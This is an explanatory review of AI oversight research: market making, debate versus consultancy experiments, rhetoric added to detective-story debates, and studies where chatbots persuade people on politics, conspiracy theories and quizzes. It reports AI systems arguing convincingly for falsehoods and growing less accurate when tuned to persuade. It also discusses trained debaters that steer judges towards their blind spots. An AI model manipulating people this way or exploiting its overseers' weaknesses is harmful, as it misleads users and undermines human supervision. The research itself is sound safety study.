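*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes rewarding one model, the trader, for how far it moves another model's prediction of the judge's final belief. The trader writes an argument meant to move the prediction in either direction. The other model, the predictor, revises its prediction, and they repeat this until the prediction stops moving. The predictor gets a higher reward the closer it comes to the judge's final belief. After training, the developers keep the predictor and discard the trader.

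Hubinger compares this to a prediction market, where a "yes" share pays $1 if the answer is yes. Suppose a share costs 60 cents, and a trader knows an argument that would raise the price to 90 cents. The trader can buy shares, reveal the argument and make a 50% profit. If the argument would instead lower the price to 30 cents, the trader can buy "no" shares at 40 cents, reveal the argument and sell them at 70. A price that no argument can move is therefore an estimate of what the judge would believe after hearing every argument.

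In Irving and colleagues' holiday example, a trader might object that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. An inexperienced predictor would lower its estimate for Bali. A better one would expect the judge to learn later that the passport can be expedited, so it would leave the estimate unchanged. The trader would then earn nothing from the objection.

The trader must care only about the next change in price. Moving the price straight from 50 to 90 earns 40 points, but pushing it down to 20 and then up to 90 earns 100. A trader that plans ahead might also release its information in small pieces. Hubinger notes that this problem already led Paul Christiano to reject a similar idea from Katja Grace, who proposed paying a liar whenever their information changes your mind. Hubinger thinks it would be easier for developers to check that a model doesn't plan beyond a single step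 than to check how far ahead it plans.

A stable price can still be wrong. Hubinger accepts that a judge may find false arguments more convincing than true ones, and hopes that letting the trader question earlier versions of itself would expose lies.

A reader raised another problem, using the example of a judge who can add only two numbers at a time. In a debate, the debaters can narrow their disagreement to one sum, so a list of a thousand numbers takes about ten steps. A market judge has no reason to trust the trader's claim about the sum of half the list and would have to see every addition. Hubinger answered that the trader could cite the market's own price for each half, because the predictor would already have learned to price shorter lists correctly. The reader replied that other subjects may have no clear order from simple to hard questions, so two wrong prices could support each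 other.

Hubinger's post proposes experiments but reports none. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) has since adapted market making to groups of language models that trade on their beliefs.

### The trouble with a sincere opinion

In both schemes, the judge gives a sincere opinion. Some AI safety researchers object that sincere opinions are poor feedback on how well someone argued. Early in training, both debaters argue badly, and they may make false statements just as often when their answer is true as when it is false. If so, catching Alice in a false statement doesn't make a sincere judge more confident in Bob's answer, and Bob gets no reward for catching her.

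Debaters may also have no reason to break a problem into parts. Suppose the judge can add only two numbers, and Alice says that a long list sums to 91 because its halves sum to 50 and 41. The judge can't check either half. If the judge doesn't trust Alice yet, the two extra claims add nothing to her case and give Bob more to attack, so she does better by stating the total and refusing to explain it.

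The opposite problem appears late in training if Alice always answers first and has learned to pick the truth. The judge then believes whatever she says and has little reason to listen to Bob.

The best reply is to give the judge a rule for unchallenged claims. When no time is left, the judge makes a best guess. Otherwise, the judge assumes that an unchallenged claim would have survived a debate one round shorter. If Bob disputes the 50, he and Alice narrow the dispute to a sum the judge can do, as in the prime-counting debate. Splitting the sum now helps Alice, because an unchallenged split counts in her favour.

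With well-trained debaters, a sincere judge would reason this way without being told to, since Bob would have challenged a false claim if he could win by doing so. With untrained debaters, that assumption is often false. It is also unclear how much a judge can conclude from knowing that a claim would survive a debate of a given length. The latter problem is easier to fix, because researchers can assign the sides at random, as Bowman's protocol does.

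Judges who get feedback may work out some of these rules themselves. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges usually ruled strongly against a debater caught in an obvious lie, though nobody had told them to punish lies heavily. A sincere judge should do this once lying has become a sign that a debater is defending the wrong answer. If judges catch debaters lying in 30% of debates when their answer is false and in 5% when it is true, catching a lie multiplies the odds that the opponent is right by 6.

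### Skilled human debaters

Michael and colleagues tested the scoring with people because the language models of the time argued too poorly. They recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, to debate and judge questions about science-fiction stories like those Khan and colleagues later used. Judges saw only the parts of a story that the debaters quoted. After each round, the judge stated a probability and decided whether to hear more.

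Each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability the judge finally gave their answer. The judge's score was

log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of times the judge continued

Judges get the best average score under this rule by reporting what they believe. A judge who believes an answer is 75% likely and reports 75% will average −0.81 before the deduction for extra rounds. Reporting 95% would average −1.14, because the occasional confident mistake lowers the score so much, and reporting 50% always scores −1.

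| Arrangement | Judge's accuracy | Judge's average score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People debate | 84% | −0.89 | 0.11 |
| A person acts as consultant | 74% | −1.24 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 debates | 78% | −1.20 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 acts as consultant | 80% | −1.16 | 0.17 |

The calibration error is the average gap between the judges' final confidence and how often they were right. Only the judges of human debates scored above −1, which a judge would get by reporting 50% at the start and stopping. The other judges were right about three times in four or more, but lost too many points to extra rounds and confident mistakes. A judge who was right 74% of the time and always reported 74% would have averaged −0.83 before the penalty for extra rounds, which was at most about 0.2.

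When judges of human debates were at least 95% confident, they were right 88% of the time. High confidence was therefore some evidence of truth, but 88% is only four points above the average for all human debates. Confidence of at least 95% implies odds of at least 19 to 1 that the judge is right, but the actual odds were about 7 to 1. In all four arrangements, judges were overconfident when they reported 90% or more. Below that, judges of human debates were underconfident and judges of human consultancies were overconfident.

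Human consultants who argued for a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 defended a wrong answer (87%) than a right one (74%), perhaps because its lies were clumsy and easy to spot. Replacing GPT-4 with skilled people raised judges' accuracy in debates and lowered it in consultancies, although the differences between GPT-4 and people weren't statistically significant. Khan and colleagues later saw the same pattern when they made their models more persuasive.

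In 52% of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge couldn't get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. The most common problem in mistaken debate verdicts, found in 46% of them, was that the honest debater didn't use the evidence well. In a quarter of them, the judge stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Almost all of Michael and colleagues' judges started near 50%, because they had no opinion about a story they hadn't read. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people have strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks.

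Judges gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, went through three rounds with GPT-4o, and answered again. GPT-4o had scientific sources to cite, and the judges could question it. Each arrangement had 448 sessions:

| Judges | Debate: accuracy before and after | Consultancy: accuracy before and after | Debate's lead at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10 points |
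| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

Debate's often-quoted gains of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics are its leads over consultancy. Debate helped both groups equally, by about 7 points from where they started. The leads differ because consultancy made mainstream judges worse and sceptics somewhat better. The 4.7-point lead wasn't statistically significant.

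Mainstream judges did badly in consultancies because they gave up correct answers. When a consultant disagreed with their first answer, it persuaded them 78% of the time if it was right and 61% of the time if it was wrong. For sceptics, the figures were 72% and 39%. For both groups together, they were 75% and 51%, so being persuaded had a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 in favour of the consultant being right. This is close to the 1.37 that Jones and colleagues measured in first conversations with their AI adviser.

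Consultancy also made judges surer of their mistakes than debate did. Among mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by 20.0% with a consultant and by 9.9% with a debate. Among sceptics who were right both times, confidence rose more with a debate (16.7%) than with a consultant (10.4%).

Rahman and colleagues combined accuracy and confidence in a Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and what turned out to be true. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Debate judges did slightly better than that, at 0.231, while consultancy judges did worse, at 0.335. Some judges may have used low numbers to mean that they were guessing, which would distort both scores. In both debate and consultancy, judges were most overconfident when they gave probabilities above 80%.

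### People who change their minds and models that don't

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported on debates about developments such as mirror life and exascale computing, topics where most people have only weak opinions. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of each debate.

Of 92 people who read a debate, 19 switched from a wrong answer to a right one and 4 switched the other way. Of 80 who talked to a consultant, 16 switched to a right answer and 18 to a wrong one, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Average confidence still rose more with consultancy, from 57 to 73 out of 100, than with debate, from 58 to 68.

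The gap between the two groups' final accuracies, 57.6% and 48.8%, could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that the groups differed in which way people switched. Debate most helped people who began with a false general belief about the topic, such as that nobody had ever built a working supersonic aircraft. Their accuracy on the specific questions rose from 20% to 44%, so most of their answers were still wrong.

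People who were more confident after a debate were right more often. Of everyone who read a debate, including those who later discussed it in groups, 61.3% were right. This rose to 74.0% among those at least 75% confident and 75.0% among those at least 85% confident, though the latter gave only 27.6% of the judgments. When Carro and colleagues combined judges into groups of three, 47 of the 72 groups were right with votes weighted by confidence, compared with 45 with votes counted equally.

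Language models were much less consistent as judges. Carro and colleagues tested them with their own beliefs, and also with a prompt that gave half of them a false general belief about the topic:

| Judge | Own beliefs: accuracy before and after debate | Beliefs from a prompt: accuracy before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4%* | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
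| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1%* |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

*Statistically significant change.

Three small open models also became less accurate after debates when they used their own beliefs. Gemma-3-4B did worst, falling from 72.3% to 47.5%.

The averages combine changes in opposite directions. Debate raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 91% to 93% when the prompt gave it a true belief, but lowered it from 13% to 8% when the belief was false. In both cases, debate moved the model further toward the belief in the prompt. The prompt may have caused some of this, because it asked the model both to keep to a point of view and to revise it for good reasons.

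Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks. The models judging their debates probably knew most of the facts from training, so they had little to learn. Rahman and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their debaters could cite sources. GPT-4o, judging in the role of someone with a given background and set of COVID-19 beliefs, reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the small models that got worse in Carro and colleagues' debates, reached 70.7% after debate on the COVID-19 claims, 19 points higher than with a consultant.

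Confidence was also a poor guide when models discussed a debate with one another. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge that alone had the right answer was more confident, on average, than one that alone had the wrong answer. But the judge with the right answer gave in more often, 29% of the time compared with 21%, though this difference could be due to chance.

### Changing the right minds

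Consultants and debates changed about as many wrong minds. They differed in what they did to people who were already right:

| Judges | Debate: wrong judges who switched | Debate: right judges who switched | Consultancy: wrong judges who switched | Consultancy: right judges who switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, initial confidence below 40% | 61.5% | 11.8% | 53.6% | 40.7% |
| COVID-19, initial confidence 40–70% | 50.0% | 20.2% | 46.5% | 35.6% |
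| COVID-19, initial confidence above 70% | 33.3% | 13.1% | 41.9% | 26.7% |
| Scientific developments, all judges | 35% | 11% | 41% | 44% |

After a debate, judges were 2.5 to 5 times as likely to change their answer if it was wrong as if it was right. After a consultancy, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.6. A change of mind after a debate is therefore fairly good evidence that the first answer was wrong, but after a consultancy it is weak evidence or none.

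In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges gained about nine times as much information per round from debates as from consultancies, even though human consultants quoted more of the story per round than debaters did (402 characters compared with 362). Michael and colleagues think a claim becomes more reliable when an informed opponent could have refuted it and didn't. Consultants have no opponent to test their claims, so they have to rely more on quotations, which they choose themselves.

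A developer can partly detect inflated confidence in judges without knowing the correct answers. Rahman and colleagues assigned their consultants a side at random, so the consultants were right only about half the time. Judges agreed with the consultant's side in 50% of sessions at first and in 73% by the end. This increase alone doesn't prove an error, because calibrated judges could end up leaning very slightly towards most consultants. But if the judges' average confidence in the consultant's side also rises, they must be giving the arguments too much weight, because the increase breaks the rule about average beliefs from the courtroom example.

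## Detective-story debates with rhetoric added to one side

A calibrated judge gives no weight to a confident tone, but people may. In his 2017 Slate Star Codex essay *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander calls rhetoric a symmetric weapon because it works as well for a bad cause as for a good one. A health agency can make a moving documentary about smoking, but so can a tobacco company. He thinks careful logical argument is asymmetric because it favours whoever is right. Supervising AI by debate depends on judges who respond mainly to careful logical argument.

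Liu and colleagues measured how much rhetoric sways people who also hear the other side. They used four short mysteries with known culprits, about a missing quarterback, a diamond necklace, a briefcase stolen on a train and a school trophy. In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit and another accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had found most suspicious. The judges never saw the story. Each debater spoke three times, first laying out facts that helped its case, then arguing, then rebutting.

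Each of the four mysteries had one plain debate. Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals to add one of four rhetorical techniques, and left the other side's speeches unchanged. They applied each technique to the culprit's accuser and to the rival's accuser, in two versions each, which made 64 altered debates.

| Technique | What the altered side did | Shift towards that side, in percentage points | 95% interval |
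|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Presented one early point as the standard for weighing everything else, and kept returning to it | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Overlooked fallacies | Used faulty reasoning, such as pretending that only two explanations were possible | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Described ordinary facts in legal or forensic terms | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Spoke at greater length and added a second reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

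The researchers recruited 369 people online. Each judged one debate and earned a bonus for siding with the debater who accused the real culprit. Pooled across the four techniques, added rhetoric shifted verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the individual techniques run from 7.1 to 11.1 points. None is statistically significant alone, since only 72 to 76 people judged each technique, and there is no sign in the data that one works better than another.

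### Separating influence from truth

An experiment that gives rhetoric only to the false side can't measure the effect of rhetoric as clearly. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) had one copy of a language model explain a true answer neutrally while another forcefully defended a falsehood, such as the claim that sharks can't get cancer. A third copy judged the debate. If the judge picks the falsehood, the forceful style may have persuaded it, or it may be that it would have given the same answer without the debate.

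Liu and colleagues gave the same techniques to each side in turn, which separates the two effects. Suppose the evidence moves judges *t* points towards the culprit and rhetoric moves them *r* points towards whoever uses it. Starting from an even split, the share of judges who choose the culprit is then

50 + *t* + *r* when the culprit's accuser uses the rhetoric

50 + *t* − *r* when the rival's accuser uses it

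Liu and colleagues' totals imply that these shares were about 60% and 43%. Half the gap between them is the 8.6-point shift, *r*. The two shares average about 51.5%, so *t* is 1.5 points, and rhetoric influenced the verdicts several times as much as the truth did.

Arguing for the true culprit gave little advantage even without rhetoric. Of the 72 people who judged a plain debate, 37 (51%) chose the culprit, about what guessing would achieve. On the website that hosts the trophy mystery, 1,161 readers had voted the culprit guilty and 190 the rival, whereas people who judged debates about that mystery and explained their verdicts were right 51% of the time. The website's readers were different people choosing among more suspects, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the debates lost much of the evidence in the stories.

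The experiment is a limited test of how much rhetoric harms judges' accuracy, because judges barely favored the true side even without rhetoric, and undecided judges are the easiest to move. In Liu and colleagues' fitted model, rhetoric multiplies the odds that a judge picks the side using it by 1.44. If that factor held elsewhere, rhetoric on the false side would cut the true side's share of verdicts from 50% to 41% where judges are evenly split, but only from 90% to 86% where the evidence is strong.

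### Confidence and suspicion

Judges rated their confidence from 1 to 7, but more confident judges were not more accurate, and the 107 who gave a 6 or 7 were right less than half the time. So a judge's high confidence was no reason to trust the verdict more. In Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 debates, by contrast, judges' confidence was better calibrated after a debate than after a consultancy.

More confident judges were slightly more likely to have chosen the side with added rhetoric, with 19% higher odds for each extra point of confidence, though this result was barely significant. In a separate study, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), freelancers researched GPT-4's answers to questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The research made them more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

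A judge who recognises rhetoric can discount it, but few judges recognised it. After giving their verdicts, 55% of those who had read an altered debate said they had noticed biased debating, but so did 49% of those who had read a plain one. Only 30% could say which side the rhetoric came from. These judges had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Recognising the rhetoric may have protected them, but they answered after the verdict, and people who have just rejected a debater's case may be readier to call that debater biased. The judges who identified the side were no more accurate than the others, and judges who said they knew the technique well chose the side using it just as often.

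### Screened debates

Before showing an altered debate to people, Liu and colleagues showed it to six language models. They kept it only if at least one model switched to the altered side and none switched away, and otherwise generated a new version. So the 8.6-point effect was measured with rhetoric that had already swayed at least one model. Rhetoric that a debater happened to use, without this selection, might have a smaller effect.

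The screening can't have created the effect on people, because no person's verdict influenced which debates the researchers kept. But it does make the models' verdicts useless as a separate test, because the researchers selected debates in which rhetoric shifted those verdicts. The models chose the culprit 54% of the time in plain debates, 78% when the culprit's accuser used rhetoric and 28% when the rival's accuser did. Rhetoric therefore shifted their verdicts by about 25 points, nearly three times as much as it shifted people's.

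Training a debater to win would also select for whatever persuades the judge, and far more strongly. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that optimising AI systems that do safety research concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Liu and colleagues instructed their debaters to use each technique and didn't study whether training would produce it, so a debater trained against human judges could gain more than 8.6 points, or training could favour evidence over these techniques.

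*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (UK AISI, 2025) suggests a partial remedy for predictable errors. The opponent may change the judge's answers to a small share of simple questions, say 1%, and a claim succeeds only if its argument still holds after these changes. This protects against judges who are wrong about at most 1% of questions. But trained debaters may steer towards unusual questions where judges are wrong far more often, so an error rate measured on ordinary questions may not apply.

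### Rhetoric that nobody could answer

Liu and colleagues kept the opponent's speeches fixed, so they could attribute any change in the verdict to the rewritten side. But the opponent then couldn't point out a fallacy, translate the jargon or answer the extra reason. The experiment therefore measures the effect of unanswered rhetoric and doesn't test whether a lie is easier to refute than to tell.

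A chance to reply might have reduced the shift. The World Health Organization's European office advises people who face a vocal vaccine opponent to state the scientific facts or expose the rhetorical technique. For instance, they can answer a demand that vaccines be 100% safe by pointing out that no medical product is. According to *A call for immediate action to increase COVID-19 vaccination uptake*, a series of randomised trials supported both strategies. But Arnesen and colleagues found that replies added at most two points to a judge's accuracy in reading-comprehension debates, so replies might have removed only part of the shift.

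In the verbosity debates, the extra length included extra facts. One judge of the necklace mystery sided with the wordier debater because the accused colonel wore a baggy suit with large pockets that could have hidden the necklace. The pockets were part of the second of two reasons the researchers had prepared for accusing him, so this judge may have responded to an additional argument as much as to its length. The verbosity estimate, the largest of the four, is therefore the least certain to measure rhetoric alone.

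### Four stories

Each story appeared in versions with rhetoric added to one side and versions with it added to the other, so a story's difficulty alone couldn't produce the 8.6 points. But the interval of 2.9 to 14.2 accounts only for variation in who took part, and it would probably be wider if it also accounted for the choice of stories. The result is weak evidence about scientific or technical questions.

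The choice of stories matters more to the other findings. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 72% for the missing quarterback to 29% for the briefcase, so four different stories could have produced a baseline far from 51%. Judges who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time and the rest 46%, but most of that gap comes from the necklace story, where the thief's high heels had marked the carpet. There, 29 of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. In the quarterback story, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest.

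### What a fixed bonus does to the evidence

Suppose debates work much better than these did, and the true side wins 80% of the time when nobody uses rhetoric. Its odds of winning are then 4 to 1, and a win has a likelihood ratio of 80/20, or 4. Suppose also that rhetoric multiplies a debater's odds of winning by a fixed factor, either 1.44, as in Liu and colleagues' model, or 4, which a trained debater might achieve.

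As with a judge's bias towards length, the bonuses cancel if both debaters use rhetoric. If one debater always uses it and the other never does, the one who uses it wins 85% of the time with a true answer (odds of 4 × 1.44) and 26% with a false one (odds of 1.44/4), so the likelihood ratio of that debater's win drops to about 3.2. A win for the other debater becomes stronger evidence, because they won without the bonus.

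| Who uses rhetoric | Whose win | Likelihood ratio with a bonus of 1.44 | Likelihood ratio with a bonus of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, or both debaters | Either debater | 4 | 4 |
| One debater, whether right or wrong | The one who uses it | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| One debater, whether right or wrong | The other | 5.0 | 8.5 |
| Only the debater with the false answer | Either debater, if the outsider can't spot rhetoric | 2.8 | 1 |

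In the last row, the bonus is as strong as the evidence, so the verdict is uninformative. An outsider could identify the false answer from the style alone if they could recognise the rhetoric and knew that only liars used it, but Liu and colleagues' participants were poor at recognising it.

The cancellation in the first row is an assumption, because Liu and colleagues never gave rhetoric to both sides of the same debate. If jargon and length from both debaters also distracted judges from the evidence, so that the true side's odds of winning fell from 4:1 to 2:1, the likelihood ratio of every win would halve, even though neither debater had gained an advantage.

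## Chatbots optimised to persuade with no opponent

The judges of the detective-story debates heard both sides, even when one side had extra rhetoric. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice usually hears only the chatbot, and the company or campaign that runs it can adjust it until more people agree with it. This is a consultancy, except that the person may not know the consultant has a side.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied such adjustments on a large scale in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. They collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 adults in the United Kingdom, who discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model that tried to move them towards an assigned view, and rated the statement again. The researchers measured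 persuasiveness as the difference between these people's average final rating and that of a control group who had no such conversation. They also used a language model to check 466,769 of the chatbots' factual claims, and professional fact-checkers to test that model's ratings.

### More claims, more agreement

Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, and using ten times as much computing in training was associated with an extra 1.6 points of agreement. Later training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI released about seven months apart differed by 3.5 points, though they were thought to be the same size.

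The researchers also trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the listener. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that two open models achieved without it, and made the smaller one about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. The training methods they tried raised persuasiveness by up to 51%.

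The chatbot's instructions mattered too. Of eight instructions, the one that asked for facts and evidence worked best. Its effect was 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from a plain request to be as persuasive as possible. An instruction to appeal to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain request. Tailoring the argument to personal information about the listener added less than half a point.

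The successful methods worked mostly by increasing the number of factual claims. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim in a conversation went with about 0.3 points more agreement. When the researchers combined the most persuasive settings, the chatbots made 22.5 claims per conversation, up from an average of 5.6, and their effect was 15.9 points, up from 9.4. At 0.3 points each, the 17 extra claims would account for about 5 of the extra 6.5 points.

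Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested the role of facts more directly. An AI tried to argue Americans out of conspiracy theories they believed, and the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time. Warning people that the AI would try to change their minds gave them reason to wonder what it was leaving out, but it remained about as persuasive. The same was true when the researchers presented the exchange as a debate or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. The AI became substantially less persuasive only when they told it to persuade without facts or arguments. Halving the length of its replies made little difference, so the number of claims can't be the whole explanation.

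### Why accuracy fell

The methods that made Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. When instructed to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made claims that were accurate 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. Picking the most persuasive of 12 replies lowered the open models' accuracy by about 2 points. In the most persuasive settings, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

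The chatbots made far more claims in the most persuasive settings, both accurate and inaccurate, so their greater persuasiveness does not by itself show that false claims persuade better than true ones. The averages imply that a typical conversation contained about 4.7 accurate claims and 0.9 inaccurate ones, compared with about 15.8 and 6.8 in the most persuasive settings. The more than threefold increase in accurate claims could explain the gain in persuasiveness on its own. A model that has to produce four times as many claims may also run short of well-supported ones.

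Hackenburg and colleagues tested in two ways whether falsehood itself makes a chatbot more persuasive. After controlling for the total number of claims, they found no evidence that conversations with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive. They also told one model to use made-up information, and it became no more persuasive. This second test is weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

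This experiment shows how much conviction can change while the merits of a policy stay the same. One change to the chatbot's instructions raised the effect by 27%, though those instructions have no bearing on whether a policy is wise. An outsider who learns that a chatbot changed many minds about a policy therefore needs to know how its owner set it up before drawing any conclusion about the policy. Nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio for truth from this experiment, because the participants rated political opinions, which have no answer key.

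Listeners also can't treat a chatbot's omissions as bad news, the way the sceptical buyer treats a seller's, because few people know what it could have told them about a political issue.

### Into and out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, compared arguments for true and false conclusions. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and then had a model argue either for it or against it. A fact check rated about 91% of the theories false, so arguing against a theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth. People rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after:

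| Model | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | Share of its claims for the theory that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
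| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

In the first two rows, the model moved people about as far towards falsehood as towards the truth, so the average change in belief is almost no evidence of which side was right. Some of the newer models moved people further towards the truth, and others further away from it.

People's ratings of the arguments didn't reliably show which side was right either. In the first study, they rated the strength of the arguments for conspiracy theories at 4.1 out of 5 and the arguments against them at 3.8. Across all four studies, though, people rated the AI slightly better overall when it argued against the theory.

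Very large changes of mind were better evidence. With the first model, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved at least 40 points towards the AI's side, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. That is a likelihood ratio of 2.3, which would raise an outsider's confidence that the AI's side was right from 50% to 70%. But the scale may explain part of the difference. People started at an average of 55, so they had more room to move down than up, and anyone who started above 60 couldn't rise by 40 points.

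Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it about two thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories and roughly as effective as before at arguing against them. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it made no real attempt, and often ended up arguing against the theory once it started listing facts. When it did try, it still had 64% of the effect it had without the instruction. Even without the instruction, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 11 to 12 points. The model could pick suggestive facts and leave out their context, and people gave those facts too much weight, as the naive buyer did with the seller's three good signs.

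Unlike the other recent models, GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theory in only 21% of the conversations where the researchers asked it to, and it argued against the theory in most of the others. Belief in the theory fell by an average of 14 points. Someone who knew that their chatbot would rarely argue for something false could learn a good deal from which side it took, whatever they thought of its argument.

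After the experiment, a second AI conversation corrected the false claims. In the first study, this lowered belief by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. The drop shows how much a reply can undo, although the correcting AI was also a persuader with no opponent, and it spoke last.

People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth study, they wrote a practice social media post before and after the conversation and estimated how likely they were to share it. The share who would post against a theory rose by 22 points after they heard arguments against it. The share who would post in favour rose by only about 9 points after they heard arguments for it from Claude or Grok, and the rise was not quite statistically significant for either model.

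### Against paid persuaders

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used quiz questions with two possible answers, so the likelihood ratio can be calculated. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers. During the quiz, a persuader chatted with them and argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for each success. A third group took the quiz alone.

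| Persuader | Quiz taker chose its answer when it was right | Quiz taker chose its answer when it was wrong | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% | 1.9 |
| Paid people | 85.1% | 35.4% | 2.4 |
| Nobody | 70.2% | 29.8% | 2.4 |

The last row is needed because the first two count everyone who ended on the persuader's side, including people who would have chosen that answer anyway. People who took the quiz alone were right 70.2% of the time. If they had secretly been assigned an answer, they would have agreed with it 70.2% of the time when it was right and 29.8% when it was wrong, a ratio of 2.4 without any persuasion. Arguments from paid people left the ratio about the same, and Claude's lowered it.

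Claude beat the paid persuaders by 3.5 points when it argued for right answers and by 10.3 points when it argued for wrong ones. In a second study, DeepSeek v3 was significantly better than the human persuaders only when arguing for wrong answers. The humans succeeded 85% of the time with right answers, which left less room for improvement.

Part of Claude's advantage seems to have come from its style. It wrote an average of 70 words per conversation, compared with 14 for people, and used more words like "absolutely" and "completely". Quiz takers agreed more with persuaders who used such words often.

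The models became somewhat less persuasive over the ten questions. Agreement fell by about 1.6 points per question, or 14 points over the quiz, when Claude argued for wrong answers, but did not fall significantly when it argued for right ones. Quiz takers who had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it agreed with Claude less afterwards (60.5% compared with 72.6%). People who already know some of the answers can catch an adviser's mistakes and then be more suspicious of its other advice.

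### Learning whom to trust

Jones and colleagues chose questions on which people were right only about half the time, so they couldn't easily catch an adviser out. In three of their four experiments, some advisers were right about half the time. The third used only advisers that, in the first four conversations, were always right or always wrong. Some of its 420 students learned the correct answer after each question, and others didn't. The fifth question was the one the student had answered most confidently and correctly, and every adviser argued against the student's answer. This is how often students switched to the adviser's false answer:

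| | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% | 3.2 |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% | 0.8 |

These ratios are evidence about the adviser's record but not about the claim, because the claim was false every time. With feedback, an outsider who learned that a student had been convinced could multiply by 3.2 the odds that the adviser had a good record. Without feedback, the ratio was close to 1, and the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. Students who had learned to trust a reliable adviser were also misled most often once it started arguing for something false.

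The first four conversations do show what a conviction reveals about the claim, because the reliable adviser always argued for the truth and the unreliable one never did. Among people who initially disagreed with the adviser, the rates were:

| Conversations | Convinced when the adviser was right | Convinced when it was wrong | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, feedback: first conversation | 80% | 56% | 1.4 |
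| Experiment 1, feedback: fourth conversation | 95% | 35% | 2.7 |
| Experiment 3, feedback: first conversation | 74% | 61% | 1.2 |
| Experiment 3, feedback: fourth conversation | 90% | 42% | 2.1 |
| Experiment 2, no feedback: first four together | 83% | 53% | 1.6 |
| Experiment 3, no feedback: first four together | 81% | 48% | 1.7 |

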